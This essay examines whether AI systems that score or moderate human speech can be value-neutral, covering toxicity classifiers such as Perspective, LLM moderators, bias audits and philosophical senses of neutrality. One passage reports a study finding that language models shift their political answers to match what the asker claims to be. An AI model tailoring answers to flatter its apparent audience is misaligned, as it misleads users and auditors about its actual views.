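# Value-neutrality in AI systems that judge human speech: what it can and cannot mean

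## How software judges a statement: ratings, scores and actions

Automated content moderation uses software to judge what people write, mostly online, and to act on that judgement. Newspapers use it to sort reader comments, social networks use it to find posts that break their rules, and AI developers use it to clean the text their models learn from. A common kind of system gives each statement a score for how rude, hurtful or hateful other people are likely to find it. A site may remove a high-scoring comment, move it down the page or return it to its author with a suggestion to rephrase.

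Designers often call such systems neutral because predicting how readers will react to a comment seems to require no opinion about its subject, such as abortion or immigration. Whether that description fits depends on how the system produces its score. Suppose two comments appear under the same newspaper article. Comment A reads, "Abortion is murder, and everyone who votes for it has blood on their hands." Comment B reads, "Abortion bans are slavery, and everyone who votes for them has blood on their hands." Each likens a policy to a terrible crime and blames everyone who votes for it. Neither contains a swear word, a slur or a threat.

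### Raters and labels

Before software can score either comment, its makers need older comments that people have already judged. Civil Comments, a public collection popular with researchers, holds about two million comments from a news-commenting platform that has since shut down. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, the best-known scoring service, also uses comments that its customers send in. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 38 million such comments, weighted heavily towards English.

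Raters, the people whom a company pays or asks to judge examples, read the comments one at a time and fill in a form. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the form that Jigsaw used. Raters first answer some questions about swearing, insults, threats and attacks on groups, then respond to the most important request, "Please rate the toxicity level of this comment." Toxicity is the field's usual word for rudeness or disrespect that drives people out of a conversation. The rater picks one of four answers. "Very toxic" means that a comment is very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave a discussion". "Toxic" means that it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or "somewhat likely" to have that effect. The other two answers are "not toxic" and "I'm not sure".

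Under Jigsaw's public definition, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave the discussion. On the form, either condition is enough, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. One rater may therefore tick "toxic" for a comment like A because they find it disrespectful to millions of voters, even if they expect nobody to leave over it. Another may see nothing disrespectful in a sincere moral claim but tick "toxic" because they expect some readers to leave. The data don't distinguish the first rater's personal judgement from the second's guess about other people.

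Raters also get some instruction before they start. For the study by Goyal and colleagues, an outside firm recruited English-speaking Americans aged 18 to 35 and gave them 50 screening questions, with an explanation after each wrong answer. Only people who got at least 75% right could continue. The researchers had therefore decided how some comments should be read before anyone rated the rest. However, they left ambiguous examples about the groups under study out of the screening to avoid teaching raters how to judge them.

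Several people rate each comment and they often disagree, so someone has to combine their answers into a single label. One simple way is to use the share of raters who called the comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes this method for Civil Comments, where most comments had between three and ten raters. When seven raters in ten tick "toxic", the model should learn to predict a 70% chance that a reader would agree with them. If six raters in ten had called comment A toxic, its label would be 0.6.

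### What a score of 0.6 means

A program that learns to sort or score examples from labels like these is a classifier. During training it reads a comment, produces a number between 0 and 1, and receives a penalty that grows as its number moves away from the label. Lees and colleagues use a standard penalty, cross-entropy. With y for the label and p for the program's output, it is

−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)].

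For a comment with y = 0.6, the penalty is about 0.67 when the output is 0.6 and about 0.98 when the output is 0.9. Over millions of examples, small adjustments that lower the penalty move the outputs towards the shares of raters who said "toxic". The finished program can score comments no rater has seen, based on their resemblance to comments that raters did see.

An archived version of Perspective API's home page describes the score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic". On that reading, a score of 0.6 is an estimate that about six in ten readers would call the comment toxic, not a measure of how bad it is. "Shut up, you moron" might score 0.95 because nearly everybody recognises it as rude. A veiled death threat that half its readers miss might score only 0.5, though it is far more serious. Perspective has a separate score for severe toxicity.

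Hartmann and colleagues think even the modest reading is too strong. They say the scores track neither severity nor the level of agreement among raters, partly because Jigsaw normalised them against a test collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike in real comment sections. If 0.6 were a perfectly accurate probability for that collection, then in a comment section where only one comment in twenty is toxic, the odds of 1.5 to 1 would shrink by a factor of nineteen, and only about 7% of the comments that score 0.6 would be toxic. It seems safest to treat 0.6 as a rough estimate of how readers would vote, which depends on the comments and raters the makers started from.

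Perspective also scores a short text by itself, without information about the article it appears under, its author or the person it replies to, so Comment A gets the same score on a church noticeboard as in a support group for women who have had abortions.

### From score to action

A score affects a comment only once an operator decides how to use it, usually by picking a threshold above which the system or its operator acts. The third-party guide modsys gives two examples. A platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for a person to check. A large publisher with enough staff to read every comment might spend its extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the program is least certain.

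The actions vary as much as the thresholds. The forum software Discourse offered a Perspective plugin that let administrators warn an author before a post went up, or flag the post for moderators afterwards. Other sites let readers filter out comments above a level they choose. An operator can also rank comments by score without setting a threshold, as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) note in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, so that a high score only moves a comment further down the list. A harsher option is to delete high-scoring comments automatically.

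AI developers apply the same technique to text they collect for training, where writers can't see that their words have been excluded. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind scored training text with Perspective and removed what it flagged.

A threshold can lead software to treat two statements differently even when their scores are nearly the same. If A scored 0.68 and B scored 0.72, a threshold of 0.7 would let A through and stop B. Where an operator should set the threshold depends on which mistakes are worse, and the classifier cannot determine that.

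### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Most of what researchers know about scoring in practice comes from Perspective, a tool that grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia and launched in 2017. According to OODA Loop, the New York Times announced that June that the tool would let it extend comments to most of its articles by the end of the year. Vox Media and the comment company OpenWeb also used it, and by 2021 Jigsaw was handling about 500 million requests a day. Perspective was free, responded in a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Academics used it to measure incivility, and AI researchers used it to grade the output of language models, including some trained on text that Perspective had already filtered.

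Jigsaw's Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw will not directly help customers move to another tool.

The closure prompted Hartmann and colleagues to review 241 papers that used or studied the service, and their verdict is harsh. They first question the definition, by which toxic comments are supposed to make people leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds *reduced* the time people spent there. The same comment can evidently drive one reader away and keep another, so a single score for its effect on "people" doesn't show which people would leave.

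The same statement can also get different scores over time. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. When other researchers used a later version to rescore a standard set of test prompts, unedited, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

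Perspective performed poorly on political speech. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its scores matched human judgements of incivility with an F1 score of 0.33 at best, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Jigsaw built the tool to detect toxicity, which is a different concept from political incivility, but researchers used it to measure incivility anyway. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective also scored German text markedly higher than text in other languages, enough that a moderator would act on four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

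The missing documentation is probably the fault that matters most for neutrality. Jigsaw never published who Perspective's raters were, so outsiders could measure a disparity like the German one but could not tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. But Hartmann and colleagues also say that Jigsaw published more about its tool than its commercial rivals did about theirs, including tests that showed bias. This is partly why its failures are well known.

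### What comes after it

Some replacements also predict how people will react. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Other replacements don't predict reactions at all.

In these systems, the operator writes a rule, and a language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, receives it with a comment and returns a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two models made for this purpose. The operator can change the standard by editing a paragraph, without collecting thousands of new ratings. A rule against accusing people of grave crimes because of how they vote would cover both A and B, while a rule against trivialising slavery might cover only B. Hartmann and colleagues observe that the choice of definition passes to whoever writes the prompt.

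A language model can also estimate reactions directly if the operator asks how a named group would respond, for example what share of American adults who oppose abortion would find a comment hurtful. The model answers from patterns in its training text, without new ratings of the comment. This estimate resembles a toxicity score, except that the operator has to name the reference group, the people whose reactions the system is supposed to predict. Changing the group to adults who support abortion rights would probably raise the number for A and lower it for B. Checking the accuracy of these estimates would require ratings from actual members of each group.

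The largest shift towards language models is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as large language models. Meta reported that in early tests the tools caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said its rules would stay the same and people would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals from users who lose their accounts.

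By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that Meta's human reviewers used to handle, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. The target for certain kinds of content is more than 90% by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini, then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. The result is a hybrid in which the standard is a written policy, but the model learns the policy's meaning from how moderators applied it, including whatever habits they had.

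On 25 November 2026 the Guardian reported that some of Meta's staff were unhappy with the result. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their complaints that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, while the remaining teams, some at half their former size, struggle to correct the mistakes. One insider called it "really a mess". Meta replied that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more real violations, and that "everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules".

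Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while the hard cases get worse. Most of the successes Meta described in March concern scams, impersonation and solicitation, where few people dispute the right answer. Meta presumably counts a decision as a mistake when it departs from Meta's own rules, so even a perfect record would not show whether those rules are fair to the people who wrote A and B.

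Any of these systems will produce some verdict on the two comments. If B scores higher, B's author will suspect bias, though the gap may accurately reflect how readers react. If the scores match, a reader who believes that abortion kills a child may object that A is true and B is a slander, and a reader who believes that a ban takes away a woman's ownership of her body may say the reverse. This raises the question of whether a system can score both comments without taking a side.

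## What neutrality can mean, and how each meaning is tested

People who call a moderation system neutral or biased may mean any of at least six things. A system can be neutral in one sense but not in another, and evidence that settles a dispute about one sense is often irrelevant to a dispute about another.

### Six senses, applied to comments A and B

Value-freedom is the most demanding meaning of neutrality. A system is value-free if people made it and use it without any judgement about what is good, bad or permissible. The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued in the early twentieth century that scholars should keep their own evaluations out of their findings. Weber's own standard was less strict, since he accepted that scholars choose questions because of what they and their culture care about. He wanted them to separate establishing a fact from approving or condemning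 it. By his standard, "six in ten raters called comment A toxic" can be a value-free finding, even though somebody thought toxicity worth asking about. Deleting A because of that finding cannot be value-free, since it requires a further judgement that comments most raters call toxic should go. To test for value-freedom, an auditor lists the decisions that went into the system and fails it if any of them rests on a judgement about what is good, bad or permissible.

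A system has a neutral aim if nobody built or runs it to help one side. Suppose a newspaper's owner installs a classifier to thin out comments like A before a referendum on abortion. The aim is partisan, even if the classifier removes just as many comments like B. An auditor can't determine the aim from the classifier's scores, and would need internal emails or testimony from people involved in the decision.

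A rule has a neutral justification if every side could accept the reasons for it. The people who wrote comments A and B might both accept the reason "Readers stop talking to each other when strangers accuse them of terrible crimes", which covers both comments. The person who wrote A would not accept "Comment A slanders women who have had abortions", because that person thinks the accusation is true. The test is to write out the argument for the rule and check whether any step depends on who is right about abortion. This works for a written policy, but not for a classifier trained on ratings, because the ratings don't come with an argument to check.

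Same treatment means that a statement's political side does not change its verdict. If two statements are equally rude and differ only in political side, they should get the same score. This resembles the legal requirement of viewpoint neutrality, under which a rule on speech must not single out a particular opinion. Auditors usually test for same treatment by swapping the statement's political side and scoring it again.

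Equal error rates mean that the system wrongly flags the same share of acceptable comments from each side and misses the same share of violations. A and B reveal little here, since two comments are too few to estimate a rate. An auditor needs thousands of comments from each side and a verdict on each one that both sides trust, which is usually the hard part to get.

Equal effect means that each side gains or loses equally from the system. A site that deletes 500 comments like A and 50 like B fails this test, whatever its reasons. Deletions are easy to count, but someone has to choose whether to count comments, authors or lost readers, and one person may have written all 500 of the deleted comments like A.

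Designers who say their system merely predicts reactions seem to mean that it is value-free. Users who complain of bias usually point to effects, such as their side's comments repeatedly disappearing. The two groups can argue for a long time without realizing they mean different things by neutrality.

### Aims, reasons and effects

Political philosophers have argued over most of these distinctions for half a century, but about the state rather than software. Liberal neutrality is the doctrine that a government should not take sides between its citizens' rival ideas of a good life. Arneson (2003), in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, writes that its supporters see it as religious tolerance extended to every dispute about what makes a life worthwhile. This duty may not bind a company that runs a comment section, since the company isn't a state and a newspaper may openly have a political line,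 but the distinctions are still useful.

The American philosopher John Rawls defined neutrality by aim, meaning that the state should do nothing *intended* to favour one comprehensive doctrine, roughly a whole view of life and morality, over another. He thought his own theory of justice met that standard, but he did not claim that its effects would be neutral. The standard is hard to apply because officials often hide their aims or have several at once. For that reason, some defenders of neutrality applied the requirement to the reasons a government gives in public instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. The same difficulty arises with a classifier, because the engineers, managers and paid raters who produced it need not have shared any single aim.

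Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, thinks that good reasons aren't enough either. He imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official because they expect this to make the state look more legitimate to most citizens. They have no view on whether the religion is true, and neither their aim nor their justification involves a judgement about religion, yet they have plainly favoured one church. A comment section can do much the same if it deletes A and keeps B because its advertisers complain about comments like A and never about comments like B. Its managers may not care about abortion at all, and anyone can understand not wanting to lose money, but A's author still has an obvious grievance.

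Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost every policy affects people unequally. Patten points out that dull and unpopular ways of life survive less easily under basic liberties than under a regime that locked people into them, and liberals feel no need to compensate anyone for that. His own proposal, neutrality of treatment, compares what the state gives each side instead of how each side ends up. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want softball but only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never find enough players. The town has treated both groups alike, although the rule helped softball far more. A rule against insults likewise treats both sides alike, even if it restricts one side more because that side insults more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of state neutrality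 generally set aside neutrality of effect.

Arneson doubts that neutrality is always worth having, even where it is possible. He imagines a government that sees friendship declining and pays for advertising, school lessons and therapy to revive it. Some hermits would object, but the policy hardly seems unjust. People who run a site that discourages cruelty might likewise admit that they have taken a side and insist that it is the right one.

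Another critic, Joseph Raz, challenged the idea of equal effect itself. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains that Raz defined neutrality strictly, as helping or hindering two sides to an equal degree, and that it is hard to decide what counts as help. His example was Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, when it had no dealings with either. If one of them ran short of something Uruguay could supply and Uruguay sent nothing, it would be neutral compared with its earlier conduct, but it would be hindering that country compared with what it could have done. Raz held that there are always several such baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

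One baseline for a comment section is the unmoderated page, against which a site is neutral if it removes equal amounts from each side. Another is the conversation that would take place if nobody drove anybody out. By that baseline, an unmoderated page already favours whichever side is better at driving people out. Iwasa quotes a similar case from Alan Montefiore, in which a father who stays out of his children's quarrel in effect lets the older and stronger child win. Wojciech Sadurski replied to Raz that the parties' rational expectations determine the baseline. Iwasa objects that expectations vary, but Sadurski's answer seems stronger for a website than for a war, since a site can publish its rules before anyone posts.

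Raz also observed that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Perfectly equal effects may be impossible, but a site that deletes 500 comments from one side and 450 from the other comes closer to them than a site that deletes 500 and 50. This comparison depends on the baseline chosen. If one side posts ten times as many comments as the other, deleting 500 of its comments and 50 of the other's removes an equal share from each.

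### The swap test

To check for same treatment, an auditor takes a statement that names a party or group, replaces the name with a rival's and changes nothing else. "Republicans are too stupid to vote" becomes "Democrats are too stupid to vote". The system scores both versions, and the auditor subtracts one score from the other. A single pair proves little, so the auditor repeats this with hundreds of sentences and calculates the average difference. But if the swap raises the score by 0.1 in half the pairs and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest, the average is zero even though the party affected every score. The auditor should also count how often a swap moves a sentence across the threshold.

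The swap test is attractive because nobody has to decide how toxic either sentence really is. Outsiders can also run it on a system whose workings are secret, as long as they can see its scores.

However, the test depends on well-matched pairs, and real political comments rarely have a mirror image. Even A and B don't match exactly. A strict swap in A would produce "Abortion bans are murder", which is a different accusation from B's, and one that some people make in earnest about women who die after doctors refuse to treat them. B's author wrote "slavery" because, in their view, a ban amounts to slavery. It is unclear whether that is as grave a charge as murder. Some Black American readers may also dislike the comparison for reasons unrelated to abortion, and A contains nothing comparable. If B scored higher, a tester could not tell from the two scores alone whether the cause was its politics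 or the word "slavery".

Swapping names can also make a true statement false. Changing "Nixon resigned in disgrace" to "Carter resigned in disgrace" slanders a president who served out his term. A system that scored both statements equally would pass the swap test, but it's not clear that it should.

A system can also fail the test and still do its job well. If more readers take offence at B than at A, giving both comments the same score means making a wrong prediction for at least one of them. When readers are partial, a designer has to choose between same treatment and accurate prediction.

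### Audits of current systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran something like a very large swap test on seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models, and Perspective. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase, and some sentences added a call to exclude or harm the group. Because the researchers assembled the sentences from parts, they could change only the group.

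The systems' scores agreed most closely for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work. They agreed much less for sentences about groups defined by education, interests or class. PsyPost reports that one hateful sentence about "woke people" received a very wide range of scores, and that an otherwise identical sentence about Christians scored very high on one system and much lower on another. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured.

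These results bear on same treatment because they show that at least one of the seven systems responded to which group was attacked. If all seven had ignored the group and responded only to the rest of the sentence, some would still have been stricter than others, but the gaps between them would have been the same for every group. Instead, the gaps changed with the group. That isn't necessarily a fault. Many hate speech policies protect race and religion but not hobbies or political opinions, and a system that follows such a policy *should* treat an attack on Christians differently from an attack on stamp collectors. The people who write the list of protected groups, which rarely includes "woke people", therefore decide what same treatment means.

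The swap test does not work for slurs, because a slur often has no equivalent for people outside the group it targets. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, so that the same word may express pride or contempt. The study used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. It ran the posts through eight language models, four of them built for moderation, and through Perspective for comparison. No system reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Although these systems apply the same rule to everyone, they fail the test of equal error rates because they make more mistakes on one group's speech.

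The written rules don't obviously explain the disagreement. Llama Guard's definition of hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for characteristics such as race, and Chance and Chang argue that this definition, read faithfully, doesn't cover reclaimed use. When they added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their verdicts. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up. The community members answered on the assumption that the author belonged to their group, which a short post often doesn't reveal. Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, though a post can be unsafe for other reasons.

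Other audits from 2026 measure the political leanings of language models, which matter more now that these models are used for moderation. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with the votes of parties in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It found centre-left tendencies and a systematic negative bias towards right-conservative parties, and the pattern held when the prompts were reworded. A model with that bias might judge insults to conservatives more leniently, or it might apply a rule evenly despite its leanings. Comparing votes on parliamentary motions can't show which. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) examined ideological bias in hate speech detection itself. It concludes that the differences between models are better understood as censorship in the deployed product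 than as a result of safety training alone.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three sets of political questions and varied only what the asker claimed to be. All six leaned left at baseline but partly adapted their answers to the apparent asker. The experiment concerned opinions, not verdicts on rude comments, but a prompt from a church newsletter might still produce different verdicts on A and B from a prompt written for a student union. An auditor should therefore keep the description of the operator fixed or vary it on purpose.

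### Equal error rates with unequal effects

Even a system with no bias of this kind can give both sides a grievance. Suppose two parties, North and South, each post 1,000 comments on the same site, and 200 of North's comments and 100 of South's break the site's rules. The system catches 90% of each party's violations and wrongly flags 5% of each party's other comments.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
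| Comments posted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Comments that break the rules | 200 | 100 |
| Violations caught (90%) | 180 | 90 |
| Acceptable comments wrongly flagged (5%) | 40 | 45 |
| All flags | 220 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 33% |

The system treats both parties the same, and its error rates are equal. North still loses 220 comments while South loses 135, and many of North's members will conclude that the site is against them. South can also complain that a third of the flags on its comments are mistakes, compared with less than a fifth of those on North's. A moderator who trusts every flag equally will therefore be wrong about South more often.

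A little algebra shows why. Write p for the share of a party's comments that break the rules, c for the share of violations that the system catches, and f for the share of acceptable comments that it wrongly flags. The number of wrong flags for every correct one is then

(f / c) × (1 − p) / p.

For North this is 0.056 × 4, or about 0.22. For South it is 0.056 × 9, or about 0.5. The first factor describes the system and is the same for both parties. Only p differs, so the party that breaks the rules less often gets less reliable flags unless f is zero.

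The site could try to fix this by flagging South's comments more cautiously. If it wrongly flagged only 20 of South's 900 acceptable comments, the share of South's flags that were wrong would drop to 18%, the same as North's. But the site would then wrongly flag 5% of North's acceptable comments and 2.2% of South's, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

Equalising the effect would do more damage. To raise South's total from 135 to 220, the site would have to flag another 85 comments. At most 10 of those could be violations, so at least 75 would break no rule. If it instead lowered North's total to 135, it would have to let through 45 violations it had caught, even after removing all 40 mistaken flags.

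The figures of 200 and 100 violations depend on the rule. Suppose that 120 of North's violations accuse opponents of murder, as A does, and that the site decides to allow such accusations as sincere moral claims. North then has 80 violations. At the same rates of 90% and 5%, it gets 118 flags, 72 correct and 46 wrong, while South still gets 135 and now looks like the target. The error rates also depend on the rule, because a flag is a mistake only by someone's standard of what the site should allow.

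### An even rule with uneven sanctions

A situation like North's arose on Twitter. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, analysed 9,000 politically active users during the 2020 US presidential election. Supporters of Donald Trump were 4.4 times as likely as supporters of Joe Biden to be suspended. That gap alone does not establish bias, because the Trump supporters had also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites. A policy against misinformation that took no account of politics would still have suspended them at a higher rate.

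The difference remained when the researchers used ratings from politically balanced groups and from panels made up only of Republicans. They used these ratings because whoever decided which sites were untrustworthy may have leaned left. They also found similar patterns in data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found the same asymmetry on X's Community Notes, where the verdict depends on agreement among contributors.

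Unequal sanctions therefore don't prove that a policy is biased or that it is fair. Twitter could have been partial as well, and the ratio of suspensions alone would not separate the two causes. Misinformation is also easier to test than some other kinds of speech, because Republicans and Democrats can rate a news site without knowing who shared it, and here even the Republicans' ratings showed the gap. With A and B, the two sides would be rating the thing they disagree about, so there would be no common standard for deciding which side breaks a rule against offensive comments more often.

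### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think aiming for neutrality is a mistake. By political neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they mainly discuss chatbots. Their several theoretical premises and two technical ones don't all count against the same kind of neutrality.

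One objection to neutrality is that nobody can deal with a political topic without taking some position, because neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. This objection succeeds against value-freedom, since a site that sends A back for rephrasing puts civility above the author's wish to be blunt. But the other senses of neutrality don't require the reasons for it to be neutral. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for the sake of other values that aren't neutral. In his example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Similarly, a referee may love football and still not mind who wins.

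Fisher and colleagues add that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view is a political position too. Iwasa makes the point with numbers. If one citizen wants a policy set at −4 and another wants 6, then 1 is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, no number is equally far from all three. This is a problem for a chatbot that has to say something about abortion. A classifier can give A and B the same score without adopting a view halfway between them. However, it still needs a threshold, and Iwasa's problem applies to that choice because people disagree about how much rudeness a site should tolerate, and any level will suit some of them better than others.

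They argue that doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it favours the stronger side, as it did in the children's quarrel. If so, inaction doesn't have an equal effect on both sides, but it can still give them the same treatment. A site that publishes both A and B has treated them identically, even if one author has a thousand allies ready to shout the other down.

The remaining theoretical premise is that it is often impossible to establish whether an action was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully discern another person's intentions. This makes neutral aims and equal effects hard to prove, but a system could still be neutral in either sense even if nobody could verify it. The premise is a much weaker objection to same treatment, which an auditor can measure from comments and scores, or to equal error rates, provided that people can agree on which comments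 break the rules.

Fisher and colleagues argue that AI systems absorb the biases of the people who write, select and rate their training data, and that a language model's output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer. Randomness is a smaller worry for a classifier like Perspective, which gives the same text the same score until someone retrains it. Biased data affect both kinds of system, but developers can reduce a bias once they have measured it. Fisher and colleagues call only the complete removal of bias an unsolved problem.

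These premises rule out value-freedom and, in practice, exactly equal effects. They leave open whether a system's aim can be neutral, but they show that outsiders can seldom confirm that it is. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. No real system will achieve same treatment or equal error rates perfectly, but one system can come much closer than another. "Impossible" therefore seems too strong for much of what users want when they ask for a neutral moderator.

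### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues don't want developers to give up either. They draw on Raz's remark about degrees and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Raz is a surprising source for this, since Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. The two positions are compatible if someone first chooses a baseline, but Raz thought nobody could justify that choice.

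Four of the techniques concern a single response. A chatbot can refuse a political question, avoid it by saying something related, present every reasonable view, or answer with a warning about its own bias. Most of these have a rough counterpart in moderation. A system could decline to score comments about abortion and pass them to a person. It would have to do this for both sides, because one-sided refusals create a bias of their own. It could report several scores for A, such as the share of abortion opponents and the share of abortion-rights supporters who would find it hurtful. Someone would have to decide which groups' views to include, just as a chatbot's developer has to decide which views are reasonable. The system could also warn moderators that its scores for German text tend to be high. Avoidance doesn't transfer well, because an operator who needs a decision on A can't use a related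 remark.

Three techniques apply to a system's behaviour as a whole. Uniform neutrality is the closest to same treatment. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the system M responds to an input x in about the same way whether the accompanying information is K or L. A voter who asks where to register should get a useful answer in a liberal or a conservative state, and a chatbot should discuss Trump and Obama in a similar tone. But the system then ignores information that may matter. For example, a fair verdict on a reclaimed slur often depends on who said it.

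Reflective neutrality, by contrast, means that the system mirrors each user's bias. Each reader could have a filter set to their own sensitivities, so some would see A and others wouldn't. Nobody would impose a standard on what anyone else reads, though readers might meet fewer opposing views. This approach doesn't help a publisher who has to decide whether to print A at all.

System transparency means telling users what a system's biases are and where they probably come from. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that covers several kinds of bias, the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested the system. A label for Perspective would have been incomplete, because Jigsaw never published who its raters were. A label also doesn't remove the bias, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence the political decisions even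 of people who know about the bias.

Their last technique, neutrality through diversity, relies on users being able to compare or choose among many systems with different biases. Newspapers work a little like this. The technique fits moderation less well, because someone whose comment is deleted didn't choose the site's classifier, and for years many sites relied on the same free classifier.

Fisher and colleagues also tested the four single-response techniques on existing chatbots. They chose which technique suited each type of question and describe those choices as subjective. GPT-4o came closest to their preferences. For instance, it presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own. Two people checked a small sample of its classifications, and the agreement rate was 75%.

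## The claim that the system only predicts reactions

Designers of comment-scoring software have an answer to Fisher and colleagues. Their systems express no view on abortion and only forecast how people will react to what somebody else wrote. This is probably the best defence of neutrality available to them, and it runs as follows:

1. How a group of people would react to a statement is an empirical fact.
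2. The system reports only that fact.
3. Reporting a fact takes no side.

Therefore the system is neutral. If the argument works, it establishes value-freedom, the sense of neutrality that looked hopeless.

### The quantity to predict

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, define exactly what such a system should estimate. For a statement x and a group g, the target is

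f*(x,g) = the average of Y(x) over all members of g,

where Y(x) is one member's own judgement of the statement: 1 for "toxic", 0 for "not toxic". If 300,000 of a group's million members would call comment A toxic, f* is 0.3. The star marks the true value, which nobody observes directly. Most members of the group will never read comment A, so f* describes what they would answer if somebody asked them. Pollsters deal in facts of this kind all the time.

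Suppose a system forecasts that 70% of American adults who support abortion rights would call comment A toxic. A pollster then shows the comment to 1,000 of them, and 52% call it toxic. The forecast was about 18 points too high, and both opponents and supporters of abortion rights would have to accept that, without having to decide whether the 52% are right to object. Forecasters can predict reactions they don't share, as when an atheist knows which joke will offend a congregation. Their politics may distort a forecast, but its accuracy still depends on how people respond.

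Perspective's score had no place for g, so in effect the group was whoever Jigsaw had recruited.

### How well classifiers and people know a group's reactions

A fact can exist even if no one is good at finding it. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers on three million comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They trained eight on public collections of labelled posts and used the ninth, Detoxify, ready-made.

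They measured agreement with kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Two classifiers that each flag a random fifth of all comments will agree on 68% of them, mostly by both leaving a comment alone. If two classifiers with that flagging rate agree on 76%, they are 8 points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.25. Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two judges, ranged from 0.22 on MSNBC's comments to 0.27 on CNN's for the nine classifiers. The nine unanimously flagged only 0.03% of the comments. About 17.5% were flagged by exactly one classifier, so whether a site flagged them would depend on which classifier it had installed.

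This counts against anyone who installs one of the nine classifiers and says it shows *the* public reaction. It does not refute the premise that reactions are facts, because the classifiers had learned from different people answering different questions. Some training collections labelled hate speech and others aggression or toxicity, and the share of offensive examples ranged from 9% in one collection to 83% in another.

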